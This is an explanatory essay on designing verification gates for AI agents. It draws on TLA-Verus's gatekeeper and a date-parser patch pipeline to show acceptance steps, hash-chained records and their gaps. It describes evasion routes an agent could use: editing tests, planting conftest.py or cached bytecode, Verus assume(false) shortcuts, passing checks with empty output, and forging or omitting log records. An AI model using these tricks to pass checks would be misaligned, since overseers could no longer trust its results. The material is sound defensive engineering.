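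Keeping the expected answers outside the sandbox is safer. A trusted program sends "29 February 2032" into the sandbox, receives whatever the parser returns and compares it with the expected answer. The parser can then affect the result of the check only through its answers. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the general problem self-attestation, where the thing being checked supplies the value that decides whether it passes. They found three cases in their own software.

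Some checks pass because there is nothing to check. One gate for accounting records required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty file meets both requirements, so a worker could pass by deleting the accounts. One team found 47 gates with this kind of defect in its own catalogue of tasks, all in code that had already passed review. Line-by-line reading doesn't reveal the defect, because each requirement is sensible by itself.

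The project used 209 deliberately damaged results to guide its repairs to these gates. The repaired gates wrongly accepted none of those results, but they wrongly accepted 23.3% of results with new kinds of damage. Although these figures apply only to this project's gates, the difference between them shows why a gate needs tests that its author hasn't already used to improve it.

Hiding the gate's checks helps for a similar reason, since an agent can't tailor its work to a check it hasn't seen. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a deterministic program to judge each attempt. The agent couldn't see this program, which was separate from the tests the agent ran itself.

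### TLA-Verus and its gatekeeper

*TLA-Verus* (Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system in which agents prove properties of distributed software, for example that a group of servers never has two leaders at once. One agent, the prover, writes proofs for Verus, a program that checks them mechanically, and a second model reviews the prover's work. A separate gatekeeper, which is a set of ordinary scripts, has the only account that can merge a proof into the main version.

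The prover, the reviewer and the gatekeeper run under separate Linux accounts. The prover can't open the shared repository's folder. It can run only eight fixed commands with the gatekeeper's rights, which let it request a check, a review or a merge and exchange changes through Git. If it tries to push directly to the main version, a script it can't edit applies the same conditions as for any merge, including an accepted review, passed mechanical checks and a consistent record.

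The mechanical checks matter because Verus has legitimate ways to declare something true without proving it. A prover could write `assume(false)`, from which anything follows, and Verus would report no errors. One check confirms that the prover hasn't altered the problem. Another rejects any newly added shortcut like this, even one hidden behind a different name. The date parser's gate likewise confirms that the tests are the original ones and that the worker's code actually passes them.

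The reviewer is a model and reads text that the prover wrote, so it isn't strictly independent. This is tolerable for merges because work that fools the reviewer must still pass the mechanical checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove more generally that if a deterministic gate and a model must both accept, adding the model can't increase the number of wrong acceptances, though it may cause more wrong refusals.

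The reviewer can do more when a prover claims that a property is false. In one run, the prover presented a ten-step sequence in which two servers became leaders. The reviewer found that the first step was impossible under the rules of the system, and the prover then proved that there could never be two leaders. The proof was valid, but the description of the system contained a mistake that prevented any server in a group of two or more from becoming a candidate. The property therefore held trivially, because such a group could never have a leader at all.

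The setup is limited as a security boundary because the separate accounts still depend on a shared kernel. The main experiments measure how well models find proofs, not how well the boundary resists attack. Strelbytska and colleagues can't guarantee that their translated problems match the original descriptions, so the gatekeeper may correctly require a proof of the wrong statement.

### Accepting the date-parser patch

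The date parser's gate needs less machinery, because the worker returns a single patch and its container is already gone. Acceptance takes seven steps:

1. The controller computes the patch's hash and applies the export rules. A patch that edits a test or adds a `conftest.py` fails here.
2. The gate exports the original commit from the repository into a fresh container, with the same image and limits as the worker's. Nothing but the patch comes from the old container. This also leaves behind Python's `__pycache__` folders, where a worker could have planted a compiled module that runs in place of the source.
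3. It applies the patch to `dates/parser.py`, choosing that file itself so that names inside the patch have no effect.
4. It confirms that every other file still matches the original commit.
5. It runs all 40 tests and requires 40 passes, with none skipped or missing.
6. From outside the container, it sends in 29 February for 2032, 2027 and 2100, and compares the answers with those in the contract.
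7. It writes a record and merges the patch, provided that nobody has changed the project in the meantime. Otherwise it repeats the run on the new version.

The record for a successful run might look like this, with words in capitals in place of the real identifiers:

```
job: job-417
contract: sha256:CONTRACT
commit: COMMIT
image: sha256:DIGEST
patch: sha256:PATCH
parser_after: sha256:PARSER
tests: 40 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped
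test_output: sha256:OUTPUT
extra_dates: 3 of 3 correct
verdict: accept
previous_record: sha256:PREVIOUS
```

Anyone with the hashed files can repeat the whole run and compare the results. The worker's description of its fix doesn't appear because no step used it.

Running all 40 tests, not only the one that used to fail, is worth the few extra seconds. In a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Wang, Pradel and Liu found that 7.8% of the patches that passed the benchmark's selected tests failed the developers' full test suite (cited by Ng and colleagues).

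### A wrong patch that passes

Suppose the worker returns a patch with this function:

```
def days_in_february(year):
    if year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0:
        return 29
    return 28
```

The patched parser now rejects the birthday of anybody born on 29 February 2000, even though all seven steps succeed. A century year is a leap year if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was one. The parser accepts 29 February in 2028 and 2032 and rejects it in 2027 and 2100, as the tests and the contract require. The patch changes one permitted file, adds no imports and contains nothing suspicious.

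The 40 tests and three extra dates don't include a year divisible by 400, so they missed the mistake. There was no tampering, and a more secure gate would have produced the same result. The function is wrong for only 24 of the years 1 to 9999, the range Python's date type covers. Testing ten more years chosen at random would miss the mistake about 98% of the time.

A better check would compare the parser with Python's own calendar for every year in that range. This would take moments and find all 24 errors. It works because a reliable reference already exists, and new features rarely have one.

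A separate program won't catch a mistake if it has the same gap as the code it checks. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that independence, as they use the term, concerns who can write to what. If one model wrote the tests last month and the patch today, it may have omitted the 400-year leap-year rule both times. A person who knows calendars, or a test writer who works from the specification without seeing the patch, has a better chance of noticing the omission.

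### What a hash record can prove

Months later, a developer finds the birthday bug and wants to know how the patch got in. The hashes can show which patch the gate tested, against which commit and under which contract. If somebody has since replaced the patch file, its hash no longer matches the record. Editing an old record also causes a mismatch, because the next record stores the original's hash.

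This protection has gaps at the end of the chain. The latest record has no successor, so a person with write access could change its verdict from "reject" to "accept" without breaking any link. Deleting the last few records also leaves a consistent chain. Bhardwaj and colleagues also stress that plain hashing uses no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every hash in it. For an attacker with this much access, forging a record is easier than forging the verifier, contrary to what Ng and colleagues write.

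The usual remedy is to copy the latest hash somewhere the attacker can't change it, such as an outside ledger like Airlock's. TLA-Verus signs each record with a key that only the gatekeeper's account can read. The prover therefore couldn't forge a record even if it could write to the file, but an attacker who controlled the gatekeeper could.

With an outside copy, the chain proves that the records up to that point haven't changed since someone made the copy, but not that they were true when the software wrote them. Bhardwaj and colleagues had a run whose intact log showed that the worker had used up its attempts and failed. But a missing setting had made the agent program exit each time without doing anything.

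The chain also cannot prove anything about events that were never recorded in it. The hashes still match if a malicious test tried to reach a server from the worker's container, because the empty network namespace blocked the attempt without logging it. They also match if an operator ran the gate five times on an unreliable test and recorded only the run that passed. If the operator also keeps Docker's list of started containers on another machine, that list would show the four unrecorded runs, but not what happened inside them.
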